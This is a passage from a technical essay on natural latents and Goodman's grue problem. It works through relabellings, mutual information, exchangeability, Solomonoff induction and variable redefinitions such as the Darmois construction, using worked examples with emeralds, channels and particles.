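| Blue, late | Grue, late |

This is a relabelling because the whole record, including its colour and date, is one observable. If colour and date were separate variables, the redefinition would mix them.

Recording only grueness, without the date, merges values and loses information, because "grue" covers both green early stones and blue late ones. We can see how much is lost by taking two emeralds from the jeweller's unknown mine and supposing that each is equally likely to be early or late, independently of the other.

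| What each record contains | Information the two records share |
|---|---|
| Colour and date | 1 bit |
| Grueness and date | 1 bit |
| Colour alone | 1 bit |
| Grueness alone | 0 bits |

If the first stone is grue, it is equally likely to be an early stone from the green mine or a late stone from the blue mine. Its grueness therefore gives no information about the mine or the other stone, and the only natural latent over the two records of grueness is a constant. Less information is lost if late stones are rare. When a tenth of the stones are late, the two records share 0.32 bits, but the only exact natural latent is still a constant, which leaves those 0.32 bits unexplained.

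Grue carries less information than colour once we forget the date because we assumed that the stones had their colour in common. This doesn't show that grue is the inferior concept, since neither colour alone nor grueness alone is a relabelling of the full record. If the emeralds were instead all grue or all bleen, with equal chance, the last two figures in the table would change places. Records of grueness alone would share 1 bit, and records of colour alone would share nothing.

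### Two distributions with the same entropies

We can test that assumption with two probability distributions, P and P′. Someone divides a collection of emeralds into an early batch and a late batch, each containing several stones. The observables X1 and X2 are the colours of the stones in the two batches. Under P, all the emeralds have the same colour, which is equally likely to be green or blue. Under P′, one batch is all green and the other is all blue.

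| Early batch | Late batch | Probability under P | Probability under P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green | All green | 1/2 | 0 |
| All green | All blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| All blue | All green | 0 | 1/2 |
| All blue | All blue | 1/2 | 0 |

Under both distributions, each batch has 1 bit of entropy and determines the other, so the two batches share 1 bit of information. Both distributions also have an exact natural latent, which is the colour of all the stones under P and their grueness under P′. Each latent has 1 bit of entropy, can be determined from either batch, and makes the batches independent when we condition on it.

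If someone examines the early batch and finds it green, the late batch is certain to be green under P and certain to be blue under P′.

Swapping "green" and "blue" for the late batch turns P into P′, so P′ is a relabelling of P. By the proof above, every entropy and mutual information has the same value under both. The same is true of anything calculated from them, including the errors of every possible latent and any threshold or ranking based on those errors. A criterion that uses only these quantities therefore cannot accept P and reject P′.

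With three possible colours, there are six ways to match the colours of the early batch one-to-one with those of the late batch. Each matching gives a distribution in which the batches share log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of mutual information. If the early batch is green, two of the six matchings predict that the late batch will be green, two predict blue and two predict red.

This result is consistent with the example of the jeweller's boxes, because there two people made the same predictions in different words, whereas here they use the same words but expect different stones. As Neth puts it, "To be a grue speaker does not suffice for being a grue reasoner." A renaming can represent either situation, and it leaves the entropies unchanged in both.

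The freedom comes from the redundancy condition, which requires a function f1 that recovers the latent from the early batch and a function f2 that recovers it from the late batch. P and P′ can use the same f1, which sorts early batches into green and blue, but they need opposite versions of f2. The condition requires only that some suitable f2 exists, whereas Goodman's question about the next emerald is about which f2 is correct.

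Less extreme probabilities don't help. Suppose a reasoner is unsure which distribution is right and gives P a probability of w. The late batch then matches the early one with probability w, and the batches share 1 − h(w) bits, where h(w) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w. They share 0.53 bits both at w = 0.9, where a reasoner who has seen a green early batch is fairly confident that the late batch will be green, and at w = 0.1, where the reasoner is equally confident that it will be blue. At w = 1/2 they share no information. Mutual information therefore measures how strongly the reasoner favors one distribution, but not which one. Seeing the early batch doesn't help the reasoner choose between the distributions either, because both give it an even chance of being green.

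### Indifference between green and grue

Statisticians usually regard this invariance as a virtue, because whether two quantities are related at all shouldn't depend on the scale used to record them. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) lists the invariance among the attractions of mutual information as a measure of dependence, and notes that correlation-based measures generally lack it.

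Correlation does distinguish P from P′. If we write 1 for a green batch and 0 for a blue one, the correlation between the batches is +1 under P and −1 under P′. But if we write 1 for a grue batch and 0 for a bleen one, the correlation is −1 under P and +1 under P′. A rule of choosing positive correlations would therefore select P for a person who records green and P′ for a person who records grue. The choice would depend on the vocabulary, which is the defect Goodman identified.

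Invariance can leave a choice open in practical work too. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (2025) describes a method that looks for combinations of physical quantities that share as much information as possible with some output. Any one-to-one transformation of the best combination, such as its reciprocal, does equally well, so there are infinitely many best answers. An engineer can choose whichever is most convenient, because they all describe the same data. The choice between P and P′ matters more, because one predicts that the late emeralds will be green and the other that they will be blue.

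Asking which distribution looks more natural does not help either. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) also proves that mutual information survives a change of parameters, and it warns that a prior that seems natural in one set of parameters may not seem so in another. P looks simple to someone who thinks in terms of green because it makes all the emeralds alike in colour, and P′ looks equally simple to someone who thinks in terms of grue because it makes them all alike in grueness. A reason to prefer P would have to come from a property that relabelling can destroy, such as Neth's requirement that the order of the stones not affect their probabilities.

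Different descriptions of the information within a latent are also equivalent mathematically. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) discuss a rotating gear, whose speed of rotation and temperature anyone can estimate from a small patch of it. The same patch also gives any weighted sum of the two, which few people would consider a useful concept. Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that the mathematics defines all the shared information at once and doesn't divide it into separate concepts.

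Uniqueness up to renaming does not provide that division. Suppose the emeralds from a mine all share a colour, green or blue, and a clarity, clear or cloudy. The natural latent has four values. We can describe it by colour and clarity, or by clarity and a variable that has one value for clear green or cloudy blue stones and another for the rest. The two conditions give no reason to treat colour as the real concept and the other variable as the contrived one.

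### One-way permutations

Jenner and his co-authors also object that information theory ignores how hard it is to use information. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function f that maps strings of n bits one-to-one onto strings of n bits and is easy to compute. Since f is one-to-one, X and f(X) contain the same information, but it is practically impossible to recover X from f(X) alone.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) makes the loss precise. Let X be a random string of n bits, and ask an agent whether the number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions is odd or even. An agent that has X can answer by counting. An agent that has f(X) also has n bits of information about X, but no efficient method lets it do noticeably better than guessing as n grows, because such a method would contradict a theorem in cryptography by Goldreich and Levin. The argument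 assumes that one-way permutations exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

The same difficulty arises for natural latents. Let one observable be a random string s and the other be f(s). Both s and f(s) are exact natural latents, since each is a renaming of the other. Anyone can compute f(s) from either observable, but computing s from f(s) is infeasible. If Alice uses s as her latent and Bob uses f(s), the translation theorem guarantees that her latent is a function of his, but neither of them could feasibly compute that function.

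Jenner, Lang and Chan think this matters because people who claim that different minds learn the same abstractions usually mean that translating between them would be fairly easy. They suggest that the existing results might mostly carry over to a version of information theory that accounts for computing limits, but they think it very plausible that this would require important changes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of this kind. If f is a one-way permutation, an observer with limited computing time is more uncertain about X given f(X) than about f(X) given X, whereas ordinary conditional entropy is zero in both directions.

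Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and that the representation of abstractions had been his main work for the past month. The earlier results, he wrote, dealt only with how high-level concepts relate to each other. In their later paper, Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents make translation possible "in principle". The agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

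A limit on computation would not rule out grue, though it would rule out some very strange relabellings, such as encryption with a key that nobody has. Anyone who can read a date can translate between green and grue in one step, so the functions that recover the latent under P and P′ are both easy to compute. Counting that step against P′ wouldn't solve the problem either, because a person who keeps records in terms of grue and bleen needs the extra step for P instead.

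## The assumption that both agents already predict alike

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution. Wentworth illustrates this premise with betting in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), where the two find that their odds are roughly the same whenever they try to set up a bet. Suppose Alice projects green and Bob projects grue. After seeing a thousand green emeralds, Alice is confident that the first stone examined after t will be green, and Bob is confident that it will be blue. Their odds differ enough for them to bet against each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

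Wentworth and Lorell designed the theorem for a problem they trace to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. Goodman's two hypotheses make different predictions, and the theorem does not help us choose between them.

### Sharing a concept of the early emeralds

Alice and Bob need to agree only about the observables in question. Suppose there are two early emeralds, which they will examine before t, and two late ones. Alice's distribution is P from the previous section, under which all four have the same colour, and Bob's is P′, under which all four are grue or all four are bleen.

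If the observables are only the two early emeralds, Alice and Bob both give probability 1/2 to two green stones and 1/2 to two blue ones. The colour of the pair is a natural latent for each of them, and the theorem guarantees that they can translate. The same is true if the observables are only the two late emeralds. They disagree only about how the early colour is related to the late one.

Two people can therefore share a natural latent exactly and still disagree about the colour of the next stone. Nothing they see before t would reveal the disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. If Alice and Bob did this with the early emeralds, they could coin a word for the shared colour and agree on how to use it until t. They would then discover that they had planned to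 extend it to the late stones in different ways.

### Interchangeable in colour or in grueness

Alice is certain that all the stones match, but a weaker assumption is enough to support prediction. One such assumption is exchangeability, which the statistician Bruno de Finetti made central to probability theory. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change the probability of the sequence. If three emeralds are exchangeable in colour, "green, green, blue" has the same probability as "green, blue, green" and "blue, green, green".

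A distribution can be exchangeable in colour without being exchangeable in grueness, so assuming exchangeability involves more than admitting that we know nothing special about any particular stone. Suppose Alice and Bob consider two early emeralds and one late one. Alice treats them as exchangeable in colour and thinks the number of green stones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Bob treats them as exchangeable in grueness and thinks the same about the number of grue stones.

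| Colours (early, early, late) | The same stones in Bob's words | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, green, green | Grue, grue, bleen | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Green, green, blue | Grue, grue, grue | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Green, blue, green | Grue, bleen, bleen | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Green, blue, blue | Grue, bleen, grue | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Blue, green, green | Bleen, grue, bleen | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Blue, green, blue | Bleen, grue, grue | 1/12 | 1/12 |
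| Blue, blue, green | Bleen, bleen, bleen | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Blue, blue, blue | Bleen, bleen, grue | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Alice and Bob again agree about the early stones. Both give probability 1/3 to two green ones, 1/3 to two blue ones, and 1/6 to each mixed order. But if the early stones are both green, Alice's probability that the late one is green too is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4,

and Bob's is

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/4) = 1/4.

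They have followed the same rule and applied it to different predicates.

Anyone who wants to learn from emeralds in the ordinary way has to choose one of the two symmetries. If a cautious person accepted both, the four sequences with an odd number of blue stones would all have one probability, a, and the four with an even number would all have another, b. Any two of the three stones would then show each combination of colours with probability a + b = 1/4, as in two independent fair coin tosses. The first stone would therefore give no information about the second, and two green stones would support the same prediction about the third as two blue ones.

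The choice also determines the latent. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued observations behaves like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias is a mediator, as it was for Carol's coin. It is the long-run share of green stones for Alice and of grue stones for Bob.

### Reasons for preferring one distribution

Neth derives exchangeability in colour from two assumptions. One is random sampling, which means every order of examining the stones is equally likely. The other is that green is "observation-independent", so learning which stones are green gives no information about when anyone will examine them.

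Exchangeability then limits the prior probability that all the emeralds are grue. If k of n emeralds are early, all n are grue only if the k green ones come first and the blue ones follow, which is one of n-choose-k equally probable orders. The probability therefore cannot exceed 1/3 for three emeralds with two early, or 1/252 for ten with five early. Exchangeability sets no such limit on the probability that all the emeralds are green.

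A defender of grue could try to make the same argument in terms of grue, but the argument would need grueness to be observation-independent. Neth shows how this condition can fail, using the earlier pair of emeralds that are both blue with probability 0.6 and both green otherwise. Either stone is equally likely to be examined first, and t falls between the two examinations. If we learn that a particular stone is grue, it is either green and first or blue and second, so the probability that it comes second rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Learning its colour would leave that probability at 0.5.

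This calculation assumes that colour and timing are independent, which Bob can reject. Suppose he is certain that three stones are all grue or all bleen. If someone tells him that one differs in colour from the other two, and which one it is, he will conclude that it is the late one. The axioms of probability permit this belief. Neth says that it almost seems like believing in magic, and most people would agree. Random sampling also makes Bob's position hard to motivate. Neth suggests that our beliefs about independence may be "just how we roll", but leaves open what justifies them.

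That answer fits a common view among Bayesians, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires people to have coherent probabilities and to update them on evidence, but it doesn't fix the probabilities they start with. These starting probabilities express assumptions about the world that nobody can justify absolutely. Neth's argument is a good reason to prefer Alice's assumptions to Bob's, but it relies on colour and timing being independent. Mediation and redundancy don't imply this independence, since they hold equally well for P and P′.

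### A small disagreement about a channel

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) presents a counterexample to the claim that approximate agreement is enough for the theorem. This makes the theorem less useful, because real people never have exactly the same probabilities.

A channel receives a string of a million random bits, X1, and outputs another million bits, X2. If the channel works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a million billion) to its being broken. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and gives the same probability to its working.

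The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For example, Alice gives any particular pair of matching strings a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, while Bob gives it about 2^−1,000,050. The ratio is 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would turn one person's view into the other's. Although that is very little compared with the two million bits in the strings, Alice's and Bob's natural latents are as different as they could be.

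| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate natural latent | The input string | A constant |
| Mediation error | 0 | About 2⁻³⁰ bits |
| Largest redundancy error | About 2⁻³⁰ bits | 0 |
| Information in the latent | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |

Bob's mediation error is the information he thinks the strings share, which is a million bits times the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the channel works. Alice's redundancy error comes from the equally small chance that the output gives no information about the input. Both errors are about a billionth of a bit.

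We can make the mismatch as large as we like. With strings of N bits and a mixing probability of 2^−m, the divergence is about m bits, the errors are about N × 2^−m, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is 2^(m/2), increasing m brings both latents closer to exact while the difference between them grows exponentially, so no bound on that difference can be proportional to the divergence.

Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could change neuroscientists' whole picture of the brain, so a little evidence can reasonably change concepts a lot. The reader also suggested that people with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Alice and Bob could do this too, since both understand what a working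 channel and a broken one would be like.

The post considers three repairs. The first is to measure closeness by something other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although that would make it harder to connect the theory with thermodynamics. The second is to define natural latents over a single true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. The third is to require a particular kind of latent, made by drawing a fresh value of each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's latents of this kind still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the strings. An addition to the post proves a bound of this sort for any two distributions, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and the post calls it mediocre.

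The emerald case has the opposite mismatch. Suppose Alice gives Bob's distribution P′ probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob gives Alice's distribution P the same probability. The divergence is again about 50 bits. This time both can use the colour of the early batch as their latent, with negligible errors, but they make opposite predictions about the late batch. We therefore can't tell from the divergence alone whether two people differ in their concepts or in how they would project them.

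### Natural latents for shortest programs

Another version of the theory doesn't require a shared predictive distribution. It concerns agents who use Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Such an agent treats computer programs as hypotheses about its data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

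*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* illustrates the theory with a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender brings the right thing, although one example would seem to leave the category wide open. In the model, both have observed the same drinks, each represented by a string of data, x1, x2 and so on. A latent Λ is also a string, and a fixed machine reconstructs each drink from Λ and a further string of details about that drink. The two conditions become conditions on length:

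- **Mediation:** Λ and the details of all the drinks are together about as short as possible, so Λ must contain whatever several drinks have in common.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink, Λ and that drink's details are about as short as any description of that drink alone, so Λ cannot contain anything irrelevant to it.

If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

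K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, x is all the data, and O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of". If the customer and the bartender each find a natural latent, a short program can therefore turn either latent into the other. One reader observed that the post lacked a proven example and suggested feeding random strings to a complicated program, which should then be a natural latent over the outputs.

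Wentworth regards this version as robust to the small disagreements that undermine the original. For example, suppose a million random bits go into the channel and come out unchanged. Alice and Bob now have the same two strings, whatever they expected. Their different expectations amount to a difference of about 50 bits in program length, which adds to ε and ε′ in the theorem. The bound on the difference between their latents therefore grows by some multiple of 50 bits, which can be far less than a million. But the theorem requires them to have the same data and the same machine. If their machines differ, the length of the program needed to simulate one on the other must be added to the errors.

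An error of 50 or 100 bits is small for a string of a million bits, but it is large enough to hide the difference between green and grue. Suppose the data are detailed scans of emeralds, all made before t, and Alice has a program that generates realistic green ones. Adding an instruction to switch the colour at t, which might take 100 bits, turns it into a program for grue emeralds. If the tolerance is at least that large, both programs count as natural latents over the scans, and each is easy to compute from the other. But they make different predictions for emeralds scanned after t, since the first program generates green stones and the second generates blue ones.

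### What the language constant bounds

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to grue. In an ordinary language, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1 forever. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, the second program is shorter. An agent who uses that language will expect a 1 after ten 0s.

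The usual reply relies on the invariance theorem. For any two languages U and V that can express every computation,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is roughly the length of a program in U that interprets V. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x, so it matters less and less as the data grow.

A similar constant limits the total extra loss from starting with the wrong language. If a predictor gives probability p to what happens, its log loss is −log₂ p bits. Sterkenburg considers a predictor that averages over many hypotheses and gives hypothesis i an initial weight w(i). On any sequence of observations, its total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits.

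Suppose that, in Bob's language, the all-green program is 20 bits longer than the all-grue program, and that he considers only these two. He starts with odds of about a million to one in favour of grue. A thousand early green stones leave those odds unchanged, so he gives the first late stone only about a one-in-a-million chance of being green. When it turns out to be green, he loses about 20 bits. He then rules out grue and loses no more bits, so the bound holds, but the whole loss falls on the prediction that Goodman asked about.

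With more hypotheses, Bob could spread the loss over several dates. Each time he gives a green stone a probability of 1/2 or less, he loses at least 1 bit, so he can do this at most 20 times if his initial weight for all-green is 2⁻²⁰. The bound doesn't determine when those mistakes will occur. The constant can also be as large as we like, because we can always invent a language in which the all-green program is longer.

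The constant also does not guarantee that two agents will eventually agree. If they use different languages, each assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are some sequences on which they never converge. Neth adds that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, and that computable approximations do not always converge.

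Choosing a language whose basic terms match the real divisions in nature might avoid the problem, but the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) objects that we have not yet discovered such a language when we need to set our priors. He argues that much of the point of a scientific revolution is to create a language that makes the world simpler to describe, and then to take that simplicity as evidence that its terms are the right ones. Natural latents could help us find such a language, but we have to choose a language before we can apply the version based on shortest programs.

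## Redefinitions that combine several variables

A redefinition that mixes several variables can change which latents are natural, although a relabelling never does. Mixing keeps all the information about the state as a whole but changes how much of it the separate variables share.

### Copying a bit and undoing the copy

Let A be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let X1 and X2 both equal A, like the copied pair of coins. Either variable reveals A, and knowing A leaves no uncertainty about X1 or X2. A is therefore an exact natural latent with 1 bit of entropy.

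Another redefinition keeps X1 and replaces X2 with X1 xor X2 ("exclusive or"), which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Old pair: X1, X2 | New pair: X1, X1 xor X2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |

The redefinition is one-to-one on all four states. A never differs from its copy, so the new second variable is always 0 and shares no information with X1. The only natural latent over the new pair is a constant.

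The same step works in reverse, since X1 xor (X1 xor X2) is X2 again. A fair bit A and a variable that is always 0 have no shared information to explain. If we replace the constant variable with the xor of the two, it becomes a copy of A, and A becomes a natural latent. The total entropy is 1 bit under both descriptions.

### Colour and date as separate variables

Goodman's predicates have the same structure. In the earlier example of emerald records, each stone's colour and date formed a single observable, so translating into grueness relabelled that observable. But colour and date can also be two separate observables of one emerald whose history is unknown. If we write 0 for green and early, and 1 for blue and late, then colour xor date is 0 for a grue stone and 1 for a bleen one. Replacing colour with grueness is therefore a mixing redefinition.

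Suppose all emeralds are green, and a given emerald is equally likely to be early or late. Its colour gives no information about its date, but whether it is grue or bleen reveals the date completely, because early green stones are grue and late green stones are bleen.

| Assumption about emeralds | Colour and date share | Grueness and date share |
|---|---|---|
| All are green | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| All are grue | 1 bit | 0 bits |
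| 90% are green, whatever the date | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

If all emeralds are green, a search for variables with an informative natural latent would choose grueness and date over colour and date. That latent is just the date, which a grue speaker can infer from either variable. A search for variables that share no information would choose colour and date instead.

The blog post *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* defends colour on the second ground, using a version of grue in which an object can change colour over time. We can learn a thing's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and we can learn the time from a clock without seeing the thing. Hardly anyone learns that a thing is "currently grue" without learning both its colour and the time. The post treats this as a fact about our surroundings that someone could change, for instance by hiding everything in boxes, smashing the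 clocks and installing detectors for current bleenness. The mediation and redundancy conditions do not include a preference for independent variables, and whether such a preference could single out the right ones is a separate question.

### Two particles on a line

In 2023, Jenner, Lang and Chan made the choice of variables one of their main objections to the theory. They considered three definitions of natural abstractions, all of which require dividing the system into variables. The first defines an abstraction as the information that survives when the variables are resampled a few at a time, given the rest. The second defines it as a minimal latent that makes the variables independent, and the third as information that persists along a chain of variables. They show that simple changes to the variables can lead to different abstractions, which makes the dependence on this choice a problem.

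Two of these changes are adding copies of variables and merging several variables into one. Suppose a system consists of a fair coin A, a perfect copy of A, and an unrelated coin B.

| Observables | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| A, its copy, and B | None |
| A merged with B, and the copy of A | The side that A shows |
| A merged with its copy, and B | A constant |

With three separate observables, only a constant is redundant, because B gives no information about A. But a constant does not explain why A and its copy agree, so no latent satisfies both conditions.

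Their more interesting example is a rotation of the axes. Two particles lie on a line, and we know that their positions are both positive or both negative, so either position tells us which side of zero both particles are on. We can also describe the state by the particles' centre of mass and separation, and Jenner, Lang and Chan conclude that this description contains no redundant information. Physicists use both descriptions, and it is unclear which is more correct.

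How much information remains depends on the distribution, which the example does not specify. Suppose a fair coin determines the side, and each particle then lands independently at a random point within a metre of the origin on that side. The side is an exact natural latent over the two positions, with 1 bit of entropy. Write C for the centre of mass and D for the separation, X2 − X1. The sign of C still reveals the side, but D has the same distribution on both sides and so reveals nothing about it. No other informative variable can be determined from C alone and also from D alone, because any two positions of the centre are compatible with some of the same separations.

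C and D do share information, though. If the centre is very close to the origin, both particles must be close to it and so to each other, whereas a centre half a metre out allows separations of up to a metre. To find the amount, we can use the sum X1 + X2 instead of C, which is a relabelling. Given the side, the sum and the difference each have a triangular density, with a differential entropy of ½ log₂ e, or about 0.72 bits. The two positions together have a differential entropy of 0, and changing to sum and difference doubles every area, which adds 1 bit. Therefore

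I(C;D) = 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 ≈ 0.44 bits.

A constant latent would leave those 0.44 bits unexplained, so there is no exact natural latent over C and D.

If the positions instead have Gaussian distributions, the shared information can disappear entirely. Suppose that, given the side, each position is independently Gaussian, with its mean three standard deviations from the origin on that side. A particle now falls on the opposite side of the origin about once in 700 times, so the side is only an approximate natural latent over the positions. Its mediation error is zero and its redundancy error is about 0.006 bits. But C and D are exactly independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant.

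The Darmois–Skitovich theorem explains why the shape of the distribution matters. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that contributes to both sums is Gaussian. Given the side, the two positions are independent and both contribute to C and D, so C and D can be independent only if both positions are Gaussian. But a Gaussian position that is not fixed has some chance of being on the other side of the origin. If the particles never cross the origin and their positions are not fixed, C and D must therefore share some information even given the side.

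Jenner, Lang and Chan are thus right that the side stops being redundant, although the new variables can still be dependent. They accept that many practical problems may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they call this extremely speculative and say there is no good theory for finding it. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the physical world strongly favours some choices, but this did not fully persuade Jenner.

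### Rotating a Gaussian pair

For two Gaussian measurements the whole effect of a rotation follows from one formula. If their correlation is ρ, then

I(X1;X2) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.99 they share about 2.83 bits. Now suppose they have equal variances and replace them with their sum and difference. The covariance of the new variables is

Cov(X1 + X2, X1 − X2) = Var(X1) − Var(X2) = 0,

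and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The sum and difference therefore share 0 bits.

Apart from a change of scale, taking the sum and difference amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. For a rotation by an angle θ, the shared information is

½ log₂[(1 − ρ² sin² 2θ) / (1 − ρ²)].

| Rotation of the axes | Shared information at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2.83 bits |
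| 22.5° | 2.34 bits |
| 40° | 0.66 bits |
| 45° | 0 bits |

Variables that share more information do not necessarily have a better natural latent. No latent over a very highly correlated Gaussian pair has small errors in both mediation and redundancy (see the section on the two conditions). After the 45-degree rotation, the variables share no information, and a constant satisfies both conditions exactly. The constant is therefore an exact natural latent, but it carries no information about the variables.

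Mixing can also create dependence between Gaussian variables. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* uses the example of two particles whose positions are independent and have the same Gaussian distribution. Rotating such a pair leaves its distribution unchanged (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*), so the sum and difference are independent too. But if we describe the system by the first position and the separation, the two variables have a correlation of −0.71 and share half a bit of mutual information.

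Spirtes asks how replacing a system's variables with a different but equivalent set makes causal inference harder. The problem arises in ordinary research. Psychologists may wonder whether extraversion is a mixture of several traits, and neuroscientists who cluster tiny brain regions into larger ones may have combined regions with different functions. *Green and grue causal variables* takes Spirtes's work to suggest that no set of causal variables is the correct one, and extends the result to linear models in general.

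### Turning a continuous distribution into independent coordinates

Simple rotations remove all the shared information only in special cases. In 1952 Georges Darmois described a redefinition that works for any continuous joint distribution. If the variables are people's heights and weights, it keeps each person's height and replaces their weight with their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. Short and tall people are equally likely to be above the 70th percentile for their height, so the percentile gives no information about height. Height and percentile together still determine weight.

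In general, let F1(x1) be the probability that X1 is at most x1, and let F2(x2|x1) be the probability that X2 is at most x2 given that X1 = x1. The new coordinates are

U1 = F1(X1),
U2 = F2(X2|X1),

and so on, with each further variable conditioned on all the earlier ones. For any fixed x1, U2 is at most u exactly when X2 falls in the lowest fraction u of its conditional distribution. Hence

P(U2 ≤ u | X1 = x1) = u.

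The right side does not depend on x1, so U2 is independent of X1 and therefore of U1. The same argument applies to each later coordinate. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates the general theorem that the new coordinates are uniformly distributed over the unit cube. We can recover the old variables by finding X1 from U1, then X2 from U2 and X1, and so on, so the redefinition is one-to-one, except perhaps on a set of states with probability zero.

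These coordinates are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. Any informative natural latent over the old variables is therefore not natural over the new ones.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the coordinates are independent even if the underlying sources of the data were not. They are also far from unique, since starting with weight and replacing height with a percentile generally gives different coordinates. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti go further and start with a transformed variable h(X1,X2), which can combine the original two in almost any way. Darmois's method then gives a second coordinate independent of it.

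Running the method backwards can create dependence, because it turns independent uniform variables into the same number of variables with any continuous joint distribution we choose. For example, we can turn two independent continuous variables into a Gaussian pair with a correlation as close to 1 as we like. Redefining continuous variables can therefore make their mutual information arbitrarily large.

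### Making any function a natural latent

There is an even simpler way to create a natural latent. Let W be the whole state of a system and let f be any function of it. Take W and f(W) as the two observables. Then f(W) is an exact natural latent over them:

- **Redundancy:** applying f to W gives the latent, and the other observable is the latent, so H(f(W)|W) = 0 and H(f(W)|f(W)) = 0.
- **Mediation:** once we know f(W), nothing about the second observable remains uncertain, so I(W;f(W)|f(W)) = 0.

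The pair (W, f(W)) describes the state one-to-one because W alone does. If W is a complete record of a thousand emeralds, f(W) could be the number of green stones, the number of grue stones, or whether the number of bleen stones found on Tuesdays is odd. Each is natural over some pair of observables, so being natural over some set of variables does not distinguish a concept from its rivals.

An obvious objection to this construction is that it records f(W) twice. W and f(W) are not a factorization in Garrabrant's sense, which requires every combination of values to correspond to a state. For two coins, W has four values and "match" has two, which makes eight combinations for only four states. Requiring a proper factorization of a finite system limits how much information we can make two variables share.

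### The limit for a finite system

Let S be the set of all combinations of values of the original variables, including those with probability zero, and let H(P) be the entropy of the distribution P over S. Suppose a recoding matches the members of S one-to-one with all the pairs of values of two new variables, Y1 and Y2. If Y1 has n1 possible values and Y2 has n2, then n1 × n2 = |S|, the size of S.

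The recoding does not change the entropy of the whole state, so H(Y1,Y2) = H(P). A variable with n values has an entropy of at most log₂ n. Therefore

I(Y1;Y2) = H(Y1) + H(Y2) − H(P)
≤ log₂ n1 + log₂ n2 − H(P)
= log₂|S| − H(P).

The two sides are equal when both new variables are uniformly distributed. The entropy of an exact natural latent equals the mutual information between its observables, so the same limit applies to it.

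Two separate fair coins have four equally likely states and an entropy of 2 bits, so the limit is 0 and no recoding can make them share any information. The limit is 1 bit for the copied coins and 0.19 bits for the leaning coins, and X and Y reach it in both cases. For emeralds that are 90% green whatever their date, the limit is 0.53 bits, which is the amount of information that grueness and date share.

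Sometimes no recoding reaches either the limit or zero. Suppose two coins show HH with probability 1/2, HT and TH with probability 1/4 each, and never TT. Their joint entropy is 1.5 bits, so the limit is 0.5 bits. Apart from renaming values and swapping the variables, there are only three ways to recode the four states as two binary variables.

| Variables | Shared information |
|---|---|
| First coin and second coin | 0.12 bits |
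| First coin and whether they match | 0.31 bits |
| Second coin and whether they match | 0.31 bits |

Unlike a continuous system, this one cannot be turned into independent variables by any recoding of its four states.

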